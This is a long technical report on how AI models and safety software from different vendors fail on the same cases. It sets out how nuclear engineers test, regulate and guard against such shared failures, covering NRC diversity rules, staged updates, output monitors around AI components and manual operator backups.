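The researchers measured how alike the models were by compressing their answers to unrelated open-ended questions. If two texts take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they share patterns. The link with joint errors was modest (a rank correlation of about −0.22), but it was in the same direction on all ten benchmarks. Compression may help an engineer choose which products to test, but it can't replace the test.

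Commercial products show the same tendency. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies on 11 datasets of speech, text and images. In every dataset, all three competing services were wrong on the same item more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. On one dataset of spoken commands, Microsoft's service was wrong on 21.7 per cent of the recordings, IBM's on 25.9 per cent and Google's on 47.2 per cent. All three failed on 12.9 per cent of the recordings, compared with the 2.7 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

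The shared errors also persisted. Toups and colleagues followed the services from 2020 to 2022 and examined what changed when one improved. Cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors the service could have corrected, but only 10 per cent of those it did correct. A vendor's new version can therefore be more accurate but add little as a backup.

### Forecasts and ratings

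Grading a defect report is more like making a forecast or giving a rating than answering a quiz question. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and he concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

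This overstates the evidence, because both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome. Two people who know nothing about the questions and answer roughly 30 per cent to all of them will both be about 70 points too low whenever an event happens and about 30 points too high whenever it doesn't. Their errors will be almost perfectly correlated even if they have never met. So the figure of 0.77 is not comparable with Chen's correlations between right and wrong answers. A similar caution applies to a test in which Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate job applicants, because every model's error was measured against the same human rating.

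Spiro's other results are more relevant to the plant. All three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by averages of 7 to 14 percentage points. They overestimated most on the same kinds of question as human forecasters had before ChatGPT appeared. This is consistent with the models having learned errors from human writing, as the classifier did from the reviewers. But the comparison covers only five kinds of question, and the match narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

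*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of AI system that also scores work against written criteria. Errors were correlated across vendors and across the two kinds of system. Both kinds tended to rate work lower than human raters did, and the language models made nearly all of the cheaper system's confident errors. The study could not separate the possible causes, which included shared training, overly literal reading and a tendency to avoid the highest grades. A defect classifier that avoided the highest severity ratings would mark serious warnings as routine.

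### Two models that are each wrong on one case in ten

The leaderboard measure of Kim's team is no use for a classifier with only two labels. If both products are wrong about a report, they must have given the same wrong answer. The plant needs to know how often both are wrong at all. For two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and an error correlation *r*, this is:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

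If each model is wrong on 10 per cent of cases, the formula for the share of cases where both are wrong reduces to 0.01 + 0.09*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, both are wrong on 1 per cent of cases, so the second model is right on 90 per cent of the cases the first gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of cases, and the second is right on only 45 per cent of the cases the first gets wrong.

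| Error correlation | Both wrong | First model's errors that the second catches | Cases on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% | 13.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The second model "catches" an error only in the sense that it gives the right answer. Someone still has to notice that the models disagree and work out which one to believe.

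The last column could mislead a plant manager. A pair with correlated errors gives staff half as many disagreements to resolve as an independent pair, and they may take this as a sign that the products are working well. However, the individual products are no more accurate than those in the independent pair, and the correlated pair misses more than five times as many defects.

Chen's averages give a rough idea of how much a second vendor helps. If both models had 10 per cent error rates and his average correlations for the easier questions, a second model from the same provider would catch about 42 per cent of the first one's errors, and one from another provider about 49 per cent. On the harder set, the figures would be 54 and 56 per cent. Either choice is much better than having no second model, but both fall far short of the 90 per cent expected if the models' errors were independent.

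If the plant uses three or more models, it has to count how often all of them fail together, because the failure rates for each pair do not determine this. Suppose each of three models is wrong on 10 per cent of cases and each pair on 5 per cent. All three might be wrong on the same 5 per cent, or there might be no case on which all three are wrong. Chen shows that the difference matters in practice. In a wider test with 67 models, all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 per cent.

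A majority vote does not remove errors that most models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

### Running the test on a plant's own records

The engineer should test the two products that the plant would actually use. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Nogueira and colleagues found that combining models to write software brought less than half the gain in reliability that independence predicts. The gain depended far more on which models they combined than on the programming language or the prompts. A suitable test has six steps:

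1. Take defect reports that neither vendor has used for training. Spiro suspected that his three models had already seen the outcomes of 27 per cent of his questions. Cases like that make both products look better than they are.
2. Have engineers label each report urgent or routine from what the plant later found, without seeing the original grade.
3. Include far more reports of rare and serious faults than a random sample would.
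4. Give both products the same reports, with the settings and documents they would have in service. Run each report several times, because the answers may vary.
5. For each report, record whether both products were right, only one was wrong, or both were wrong.
6. Multiply the two separate error rates and compare the result with the share of reports that both got wrong. Do this for each kind of fault as well as for the whole set.

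The second step is the most likely to go wrong. If the old grades wrongly class every chattering relay as routine and the engineer uses them as the answer key, two products that repeat the error will be scored as correct, and the test will miss the fault it was meant to find. Using a third AI model to label the reports carries a similar risk. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others, it inflated the scores of less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Random mistakes in the labels instead create false joint failures, because two products that both grade a mislabelled report correctly are counted as wrong.

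The third step matters because rare faults barely affect an average. Suppose chattering relays account for 1 per cent of reports and both products miss 80 per cent of them. Those misses add only 0.8 percentage points to the share of all reports that both products get wrong. A random sample of 200 reports would contain about two on chattering relays, too few to reveal a pattern. If the engineer includes 50 such reports and both products miss 40 of them, the shared failure is obvious.

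The overall error rate in such a test is higher than the plant would see in service, because a quarter of the test cases are chattering relays. To estimate the rate in service, the engineer weights the error rate for each kind of report by how often that kind occurs. Mixing easy and hard reports also makes the products' errors look correlated, even if they are independent within each kind, so this is another reason to count each kind separately.

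### What 200 cases can establish

Suppose the engineer tests 200 cases, already weighted to match the plant's normal mix, and each product is wrong on 20.

| Result | Expected if errors are independent | Expected if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 162 | 171 |
| Only the first wrong | 18 | 9 |
| Only the second wrong | 18 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 11 |

A test of this size can reveal when two products' errors are strongly correlated. If the errors were independent, fewer than one test in 60 would find six or more joint errors. With a correlation of 0.5, about 97 per cent of tests would. An engineer who finds 11 joint errors can therefore stop treating the second product as an independent check.

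The same test gives only a rough estimate of how useful the second product is. If it is right on nine of the 20 cases the first product got wrong, its estimated catch rate is 45 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 23 to 68 per cent. At the low end, the product is hardly worth having. To narrow the interval to about 10 percentage points either way, the engineer would need around 100 errors by the first product, and so about 1,000 cases.

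Small correlations are also easy to miss. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint error rate, from 1 to 1.9 per cent, but more than four in five tests would show fewer than six joint errors.

If a test of 200 cases finds no joint errors, the result is encouraging, but by the 3/*n* rule it shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the joint error rate is below about 1.5 per cent. That isn't enough to support a claim of one joint failure in 1,000 reports. The uncertainty is also wide when a test does find joint errors. In one of Chen's sets of 200 questions, all 15 models were wrong on six, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.1 to 6.4 per cent.

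These limits apply to each kind of fault separately. The engineer can learn a good deal about chattering relays from the 50 in the earlier example, but nothing about a warning that the test left out. Both products could fail on a rare fault that nobody thought to include, however large the test.

### From question sets to plants

The published studies are a reason not to assume that models from different vendors make independent errors when reporting software defects. Their errors are correlated in quiz answers, legal questions, ratings and commercial speech recognition, and it would be surprising if defect reports were an exception. The studies can't be used to estimate the size of the correlation for defect reports, because it depends heavily on the task and on how the researchers ask the question.

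Chen found that whether models all fail on the same question can depend on the answer format. When models chose from a list of answers to 79 graduate-level science questions, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When they had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on 10. A list gives some models a chance to guess correctly. A classifier that chooses between urgent and routine resembles the first format, and an assistant that explains in its own words why a relay is chattering resembles the second, so a plant that uses both would need to test them separately.

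Errors in plant products could be more closely correlated than those in general models if vendors trained the products on the same industry records, or less closely correlated if each product consults different documents before it answers. The published tests also don't show how the products handle a technician's abbreviations or a report that leaves out the equipment number. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, argues that risk analysts should treat AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming independence. He lists under-prediction among its possible faults and calls for careful calibration in the environment where the system will run, much as the nuclear industry does for components.

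None of these studies describes an infrastructure failure that investigators traced to an AI model shared by several vendors. But the studies rely mainly on tests and didn't include a search of incident records, so they don't show whether such a failure has happened. There may have been few opportunities for one so far. Valiaveedu describes the nuclear industry's use of advanced digital systems as sparse, and most of the AI tools that American nuclear plants have recently adopted handle paperwork.

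Such a failure would also be hard to recognise afterwards. If two products built on the same foundation model classified a chattering relay as routine, and the relay later failed to start a pump, the industry's database would probably list the event as a relay failure, with no mention of the model.

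## Choosing a defence against shared software faults

If two safety computers run the same program, or two AI products miss the same defects, an engineer can replace one of them, add a backup that works differently, or show that the plant would withstand both failing together. American nuclear regulators have turned this choice into a fixed series of decisions, and the industry has argued with them for years about how often a plant must have a second, different system.

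### The American procedure, decision by decision

The procedure is in Branch Technical Position 7-19, the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024). Applicants may use other methods, but they have to identify how these differ from it and explain why they are acceptable.

The applicant first classifies the system by its importance to safety. A system that shuts the reactor down is in the highest class and always needs a detailed assessment. A chiller that cools the control room is officially safety equipment too, but it is less important because operators have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the plant down if those fail. A system in the lowest class can skip the detailed assessment if its failure would do no serious harm and it isn't connected to anything more important. Connected systems must all meet the standard for the most important one.

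The applicant assumes that a hidden defect has caused a failure. To decide how far the failure spreads, the analyst divides the system into blocks, such as a computer, a network or a software routine, and assumes that a fault inside a block stays there. But if several functions use the same routine, a fault in that routine disables all of them. The analyst may assume that blocks diverse from the failed one still work.

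The analyst works out how each event in the plant's accident analysis would end without the failed software. The analyst may assume realistic starting conditions and does not have to combine two accidents, such as a loss of outside power and a broken pipe.

The software may also act when it should not. The analyst treats a spurious action as the start of an event and assumes that no other accident is under way. The NRC staff warn that a spurious action can be worse than a complete failure to act. If one division of the emergency cooling system starts by mistake while the display shows that the whole system has started, operators may take longer to understand what has happened than if nothing had started.

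**What is the remedy?** For each vulnerability, the applicant can remove it, limit its effects or show that the plant can tolerate them:

| Remedy | What the applicant has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it through diversity inside the system | Each part can do the whole job, and the parts share no power supply, memory, communications or maintenance tool whose failure would defeat them all | Two different kinds of processor in each division |
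| Remove it through testing | The tests cover every combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic | A very simple logic device |
| Remove it by another technique | Which causes the technique covers, and why it works | A timer, independent of the software, that moves valves to a safe position if the software stops |
| Limit it with existing equipment | The equipment is good enough and does not have the same weakness | The separate system many plants have for shutting down the reactor if the main one fails |
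| Limit it with a new diverse system | The same, and that the two systems' commands cannot conflict dangerously | A simple backup that starts emergency cooling |
| Limit it through the operators | They have enough time, and controls that still work | A switch wired in beyond the failed computer |
| Accept the consequences | Radiation releases stay within set limits | An accident that develops slowly and that other equipment contains |
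| Accept the risk | The failure adds very little to the chance of core damage | A function that the plant rarely needs |

For less important systems there is also a lighter option, a written assessment of the design, the development process and past experience.

Exhaustive testing is practical for far fewer devices than it first appears. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million input combinations, which a test rig might test in a second. If the output also depends on the two previous sets of inputs, there are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years.

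Which consequences are acceptable depends on how common the event is. For a disturbance expected during the plant's life, the radioactive release must not exceed 10 per cent of the regulator's dose guideline, and the reactor's cooling circuit must stay intact. For a rarer accident, the release may reach the full guideline value, but the containment must hold as well.

Whatever the remedy, the control room normally needs displays and manual controls that do not depend on the new software. Operators must be able to use them to control the nuclear reaction, cool the core, keep enough coolant in the reactor, and isolate and protect the containment. The displays and controls need not be hard-wired or meet the highest quality grade. An applicant can propose an alternative if the plant is equally safe without them.

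### From a required backup to a risk calculation

The rule was simpler under the 1993 policy. As NRC staff later quoted it, if a shared failure could disable a safety function, "then a diverse means shall be required". The applicant had to provide this backup, but it could perform either the same function or a different one.

The policy loosened in stages. In 2018 the staff adopted the principle that the depth of the assessment should match the importance of the system, and clarified how plants could use the lighter written assessment. Revision 8 of the guidance added that principle to the review procedure in January 2021. In August 2022 the staff asked the agency's commissioners to allow arguments based on risk, including the option of no diverse automatic system. The commissioners agreed in May 2023, with changes, and revision 9 followed a year later. Applicants must now provide a diverse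 backup only if the shared failure is a significant risk and they have not shown that other measures deal with it adequately.

A failure counts as insignificant if it adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage and less than one in ten million per year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. The applicant must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and layers of defence. If both conditions hold, ordinary design work and checking are enough.

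The result depends heavily on the probability the applicant assigns to the shared failure. Suppose an accident that needs the software happens once in 100 years, and that without the software, the remaining equipment and operators fail on one such occasion in 2,000. If the applicant assumes that the software always fails, the calculated frequency of core damage rises by five in a million per year, which is five times the limit. If the applicant can justify assuming that the software fails on at most one occasion in ten, the increase is at most half the limit. A modest claim about reliability can therefore decide whether the plant needs a backup.

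The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade association, complained that the draft of revision 9 pushed applicants towards assuming that failure was certain, which could distort the results when combined with other cautious assumptions. The NRC staff disagreed, repeating their view in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* that there is too little experience to estimate the probability of shared digital failures reliably. The final text allows a lower figure if the applicant justifies it technically and examines how the assumption affects the result.

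More recent data have not settled the matter. Liu and Ma's 2026 report for the NRC, *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, still describes reliable failure estimates for digital components as a challenge. An applicant who claims one failure in ten may well be right, but will have to support that figure mainly with engineering arguments.

There were several related changes in 2025 and 2026:

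- In December 2025 the agency proposed to adopt the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, the engineering standard for nuclear safety systems. Comments were open until 17 February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Seeks to Incorporate Latest IEEE Safety Standards for Nukes* (2025).
- In March 2026 it released two draft volumes titled *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.
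- In June 2026 it accepted an NEI method as another way for plants to evaluate changes to their equipment, as reported in PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026).

The proposed rule and the June guide leave the 2023 policy in place. The guide could still affect how often the NRC applies that policy, because the rule on plant changes determines which changes need the agency's approval in advance. If the new method let more digital upgrades go ahead without approval, only the plant's own engineers would judge whether the software was a shared weakness.

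### Six kinds of diversity

An applicant who chooses a diverse backup has to decide how it should differ from the main system. NUREG/CR-6303, the 1994 method to which the guidance refers reviewers, distinguishes six kinds of diversity. None of them protects against every shared flaw:

| Kind | Example | A flaw that could still defeat both systems |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A digital shutdown system backed by analogue electronics | A specification that sets the wrong pressure limit |
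| Equipment | Controllers from two manufacturers | The same faulty chip inside both |
| Function | Control rods, and boron injected into the coolant | A shared signal that fails to start either |
| Human | Separate teams for design and testing | A mistake that most engineers would make |
| Signal | One shutdown triggered by neutron levels, another by coolant pressure | A program that processes both measurements |
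| Software | Two programs with different algorithms | An input that is difficult for both |

With function and signal diversity, two systems measure different things or act on the reactor in different ways, so they are less likely to fail in the same situations. Littlewood and Miller's model helps to explain this advantage. Two programs that calculate the same quantity from the same sensors can still fail on the same difficult reading, even if their code is completely different. American design criteria accordingly require two independent ways to control the nuclear reaction, based on different principles, one of which must use control rods.

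NUREG/CR-7007, published in 2010, offers guidance on how much diversity is enough. It proposes sets of differences that may be adequate and a way to score a design. The NRC staff do not accept the score as the sole basis for a decision because nobody has benchmarked it. To benchmark it, researchers would need to compare the scores of many pairs of systems with how often the pairs failed together, and very few such records exist.

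Two controllers could also score well for diversity and still share a fault. They might differ in manufacturer, processor, programming language and design team, but none of those differences will help if both follow the same wrong specification. A crude mechanical switch with a fixed limit might score lower on some counts and still work. The score can draw attention to a kind of diversity that the designers have neglected, but someone still has to work out which flaws the two systems could share.

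### The case for different designs

The best argument for diversity is that it can protect against unknown defects. As the staff told NEI, nobody can guarantee that a design is free of shared faults. With diversity, an engineer does not have to find the race condition or the missing check, only to make sure that the backup is unlikely to contain it.

Instead of building a second safety computer, a plant may also achieve diversity with existing equipment that is not officially safety equipment, provided it is reliable enough and does not share the weakness. Control systems that run all the time, such as those that regulate the water level in the steam generators, can serve as backups without extra quality checks. Their daily use shows that they work, although not necessarily in an accident.

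The experiments with separately written programs support a limited form of the argument. Majority voting among three versions reduced failures by a factor of 15 to 30, even though the versions did not fail independently.

### The industry's case for analysis and control

NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) says diversity is useful but argues against making it the automatic answer. A second system makes the plant more complicated, adds operating and maintenance costs, and takes staff away from other safety work. It also leaves some causes of joint failure in place. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) failure studies described earlier support this last point, since a different program does not protect against a faulty procedure.

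NEI's alternative is more specific than a promise of careful programming. Applicants use methods from EPRI to work through four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as damage to the core, and the plant conditions that could lead to them.
2. Find the control actions that would be unsafe in those conditions, including an action that comes too late or not at all.
3. Work out what could make the same unsafe action occur in several redundant channels, and how much the risk has to be reduced.
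4. Choose measures to prevent, detect or recover from each cause, with stronger measures for greater risks.

The Ohio blackout shows why this could work. Analysts probably would not have predicted that two processes would write to the same data within a few milliseconds, but they would have found the danger by asking what would happen if the alarms stopped without anyone noticing. A small independent device that checked every minute whether the alarm program was still responding could have warned FirstEnergy's operators soon after 14:14. It would have cost far less than a second energy management system.

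The method's weakness is that someone has to think of an unsafe action or its cause before anyone can control it. The draft of revision 9 would have required independent confirmation that such a hazard analysis was "correct and complete". NEI replied that even traditional accident analysis covers only the most credible events. It proposed that reviewers check for a sufficient range of hazards, and saw no need for the check to be independent. The final version says that the analysis should be "sufficiently correct and complete" and drops the requirement for independent confirmation.

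That compromise leaves reviewers with a difficult judgement. NEI is right that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete, and requiring proof would rule the method out. But the less a plant relies on diversity, the more it relies on the list, because there may be no other protection against a hazard the list omits. NEI also points out that the average calculated frequency of core damage at American plants fell by about 90% between 1992 and 2020, while the industry was concentrating on the greatest risks. The drop shows that this approach is compatible with large safety gains, but it is weak evidence about digital systems because the figure covers the whole plant and reflects many other improvements.

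For a system that shuts the reactor down, a simple diverse backup seems the safer choice, because an overlooked cause of failure could be disastrous and the backup's task is easy to define. NEI's approach is more convincing for complicated systems whose failures are less serious, where a second version would add many new ways to fail.

### The case for one well-maintained system

Some engineers would go further and have every plant use the same product. Their strongest argument is that when 50 plants run one program, a defect found at one plant can be corrected at the other 49. If half of them run another program, the discovery may be of no use there. Each program also builds up only half the experience. If 50 plants put one program through 6,000 demands without a failure, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. If the demands are divided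 equally between two programs, the rule gives the same confidence only that each fails on fewer than one in 1,000.

Using the same software at every plant also helps staff. Operators who move between plants find familiar screens, technicians need only one set of skills, and the few specialists who understand the program in depth can help every site. Adding a second system within a plant can also cause more false starts of emergency actions. If either system can start an action, and each does so by mistake once in 20 years, a false start will occur about every ten years on average.

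These advantages must be weighed against the chance of losing the whole fleet at once. The engineers can reduce that chance without giving different plants different systems if every plant uses design A as its main system and a much simpler design B as its backup. They then gain experience with each design at all 50 plants, and the technicians need to know only two designs. If A fails everywhere at the same time, every plant still has B. If half the plants instead had two copies of A and the other half had two copies of B, the fleet would have the same number of systems, but a fault in A would leave 25 plants without a working system.

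The standard pair also has a weakness, because a flaw that A and B share threatens all 50 plants. The engineers should therefore put more effort into tracing what A and B have in common than would be justified for a single plant.

### What hiring and lending models add

Economists and computer scientists have a similar dispute about algorithms that judge people. They call it monoculture when many organisations use one system or close copies of it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that firms that all switch to a more accurate shared algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even if nothing goes wrong with the algorithm.

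In a simplified version of their hiring model, two firms choose in random order from a pool with one outstanding candidate. A shared algorithm recognises this candidate 80 per cent of the time. Each firm's own recruiters do so only 65 per cent of the time, but one firm's mistakes are unrelated to the other's.

| | The rival uses the algorithm | The rival uses its own recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hiring the candidate with the algorithm | 40% | 54% |
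| Chance with the firm's own recruiters | 39% | 44% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Both then overlook the same people, and one of the firms hires the candidate 80 per cent of the time. If both had kept their recruiters, the figure would have been about 88 per cent, because the second firm would often have noticed someone the first had overlooked.

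Hedden and Raghavan published a defence of monoculture in 2026, and an example from lending shows why it deserves consideration. If ten banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of sound borrowers, replacing their separate methods with a shared model that wrongly refuses only 4 per cent cuts wrongful refusals by more than half. However, the same 4 per cent of borrowers are now refused everywhere, whereas with unrelated errors almost everyone would have found a loan somewhere. Which arrangement is better depends on whether the harm lies in each refusal or in having nowhere left to apply. It is also hard to justify keeping nine inferior models solely for the sake of diversity.

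These models apply quite well to redundant equipment inside one plant. The two channels monitor the same event, just as the two firms assess the same candidate, and the second channel is useful only if it can detect what the first misses. A slightly less accurate backup whose errors are unrelated to those of the first channel may therefore be better than a second copy of the best product.

They apply less well to separate plants. Plant B's system does not check a leak at plant A, so for faults that strike one plant at a time, each plant needs the most accurate system it can get. The damage also adds up differently. The tenth borrower wrongly refused a loan may be harmed about as much as the first, but losing a tenth power station on the same night is much worse than losing the first, because the reserves have gone. An argument for monoculture based on fewer total errors would need to allow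 for this.

The incentive part of Kleinberg and Raghavan's result probably does carry over. A utility acts sensibly when it buys the best-rated product, and so does a neighbour that buys the same one. Neither has much reason to consider the region's dependence on one vendor, since customers everywhere would bear most of the harm from a joint failure. A regulator or grid operator can take this dependence into account, but only if someone is responsible for the whole fleet. Under the NRC procedure, reviewers examine one application at a time.

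### Separation in time

Systems that must run the same software can still receive a new version on different days. In a staged release, the owner or vendor installs an update at a few sites first, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If there is a problem, they roll back to the previous version. Staged release and rollback together can stop a bad update from becoming a shared failure like CrowdStrike's.

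The method suits faults that appear soon after installation. If an update crashes every computer within an hour, operators will see the fault at the first site. A trial can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a fleet of 50 plants tries an update at two of them for three months, and the update contains a defect that appears on average once in 100 plant-months. The trial provides six plant-months and has only about a 6 per cent chance of exposing the defect. Once all 50 plants have the update, the defect will appear somewhere in the fleet about every two months. A trial would need about 300 plant-months, or half a year's operation of the entire fleet, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

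Several kinds of fault can pass through any practical waiting period:

- **Old defects.** If the flaw was already in the previous version, every site has it before the release begins, and rollback restores it.
- **Defects that only an accident triggers.** A protection system may wait for years without having to act. Three quiet months at the first two plants are hardly a test of what it does in an emergency.
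- **Triggers that reach every site together.** Nothing happens during the trial, and then a certain date or a grid disturbance stops every plant at once.
- **Quiet bias.** An update that makes readings slightly too low sets off no alarm, so the trial appears successful unless someone compares the readings with an independent instrument.
- **Changes outside the release.** If a vendor's product sends its questions to an AI model on the vendor's servers, a change to that model can reach every customer without any of them installing anything.

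Engineers can learn more from the waiting period by replaying recorded accidents and unusual signals at the first sites, so that the software has to handle them before the release continues. They can also leave one redundant channel on the old version for a time. The British flight-plan system shows how much this might help, because a standby still running the 2018 program would have set the Paris flight aside for a person to examine. However, channels running different versions may format data differently or disagree when neither is faulty.

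Rollback worked well for the A320 because an approved earlier version was ready. Preparing for rollback means making sure that the old version can read data saved by the new one and that staff can install it when the network is down. The old version may also contain a security hole that the update closed. This is also the main drawback of waiting to update, because an urgent fix reaches the last plant late and attackers may learn of the weakness from the fix. Owners therefore need a shorter schedule for urgent fixes, even though people write them in a hurry and have less time to test them.

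### Components that contain AI

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which is neither a requirement nor guidance. The regulators wrote that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component within a larger system will fail, and that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of safety.

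The tests of defect classifiers described earlier produced error rates with confidence intervals, but those rates are valid only for the reports in the test, or for others drawn from the same mixture. A safety claim has to cover years of service, during which sensors age, working practices change and unfamiliar events occur. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a 5 per cent error rate on last year's reports into a failure probability for the next decade.

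The regulators' statement still seems to hold. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British consultancy wrote for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), contains no such method and identifies further obstacles. Many AI models report how confident they are in each answer, but Adelard warns that these values are approximations at best and that nobody should treat them as probabilities or use them in reliability calculations. Retraining a model to correct one error can introduce new errors in unrelated cases, so an update needs much wider retesting than a change to ordinary software, and evidence from the old version may no longer apply. The report is a contractor's advice, not ONR policy, but it went through several rounds of review before it was finished in March 2026.

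The 2024 paper sorts AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how independently they act. The difficult cases are those where a failure could do serious harm. If the AI only makes recommendations, someone can check them first, though an unnoticed error could still be dangerous. The regulators also point out that one AI system used at several reactors could fail at all of them. If the AI acts too quickly for anyone to check, either it has to be right or a more dependable system has to contain its mistakes.

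Less important uses of AI can affect safety indirectly. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses turbine maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, each stop can shut the reactor down, and the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. Any defect shared by the safety computers then has more opportunities to appear, even though none of those computers has failed.

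Since they could not put a number on the AI itself, the regulators suggested getting the necessary confidence from the equipment around it. Adelard develops this into three kinds of monitor:

- An **environment monitor** checks whether the inputs resemble those for which the AI was designed.
- A **health monitor** looks inside the AI for signs of uncertainty.
- A **behaviour monitor** checks the output and blocks anything outside limits that engineers know to be safe.

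The behaviour monitor offers the best protection against shared faults, because it can be simple and does not have to diagnose the AI's error. Suppose an AI system adjusts a cooling valve to save energy, and engineers have calculated that the plant is safe with the valve anywhere between 40 and 70 per cent open. A mechanical stop or a conventional circuit can keep the valve in that range. The AI could then be badly biased at every plant in the fleet without making any plant unsafe, though they might all waste energy.

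The other two defences, environment monitors and health monitors, are weaker. To recognise unfamiliar inputs, an environment monitor may have to learn from the AI's training data, and if those data omit a type of fault, the monitor may not work properly either. Adelard concludes that plants should not rely heavily on such detection for now. A health monitor is usually part of the AI or depends on its output, so it has many of the same problems. Neither would be a convincing diverse means, in the NRC's terms, without further evidence.

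Even a good behaviour monitor has drawbacks. Engineers can quite easily set a safe range for one valve, but not for an AI that adjusts 30 valves, pumps and heaters together, because settings that are safe alone may be dangerous in combination. Tight limits also remove some of the benefit of using AI. Adelard observes that a random number generator with limited outputs would be equally safe, so the plant still has to show that the AI is worth having. Advice in words has no numerical range to check, so a monitor that can stop a valve at 70 per cent cannot easily recognise that a well-written explanation of an alarm is wrong.

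When a monitor intervenes, something else has to take over. Adelard thinks conventional software can seldom do the AI's job, since the plant would probably have used that software in the first place if it could. The monitor must then either put the equipment in a safe state or hand control to a person, who may not have done the job by hand for some time.

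## Counting on the operator when the software fails

When an automatic system fails, or a monitor takes control away from an AI, someone in the control room may have to do the job by hand. Engineers call this a manual operator action if the plant's safety analysis relies on it. It can be the cheapest diverse backup, because the plant already employs the operators and they do not share the software's faults. But they have to notice the failure, identify it and act in time, and they get most of their information about the plant from displays that also run software.

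### When a manual action counts

In its guidance on digital systems, the NRC staff accept a manual action as a defence against a shared software failure if the applicant shows that:

- operators can carry out the action reliably, judged by recognised methods for studying how people work with equipment;
- the displays and controls they use are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the automatic system;
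- operators can reach this equipment during the event, and it works in the conditions they would meet there;
- it is good enough to keep the plant within its operating limits.

The second condition can rule out controls that look independent. A "start" button on a touchscreen may only send a request to the computer that has just failed.

For the most important functions, such as cooling the core, the staff also expect written procedures for the operator's action and training in it. The controls for these functions normally have to be in the main control room and start a whole system or division at once, rather than requiring the operator to open a dozen valves one by one.

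The human-factors chapter of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, last revised in December 2016, gives the method for testing a manual action. The NRC (2016) staff ask the applicant to compare the time available with the time required, have a separate team check the comparison, test it with real crews, and then monitor the operators' performance for as long as the plant relies on them. The staff set no length of time beyond which they accept an action without evaluation, because conditions differ too much between events.

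### Thirty minutes to act

Suppose the software that should start emergency cooling has failed, and the plant will stay safe if an operator starts it within 30 minutes. The figures below are illustrative:

| | Displays work | Displays share the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the failure | 8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Diagnosing it | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Acting | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 23 minutes | 33 minutes |
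| Result | 7 minutes to spare | 3 minutes too late |

The operators are equally skilled in both columns, but in the second their screens still show normal cooling, and they learn of the failure only when a colleague in the plant calls about a pump that isn't running.

An applicant calculates the time available from how the plant would behave. The time required is harder to establish. The applicant estimates the time for each small step, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure or checking that a valve is open, from interviews, past events, mock-ups or a panel of experts, then adds up the estimates. The NRC staff warn that expert judgement may be biased. They are also cautious about the time intervals in an industry standard for operator actions, because engineers validated those intervals on analogue controls.

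One method the staff accept is to set the margin equal to the longest recovery time from any single plausible mistake. Seven spare minutes would be enough if the longest recovery, say from opening the wrong procedure, took six minutes, but not if it took nine. The staff also look more closely at any action with a margin of less than 30 minutes, and expect the applicant to check the time estimates for it by at least two methods. An action with only 30 minutes available in total will always get this closer review.

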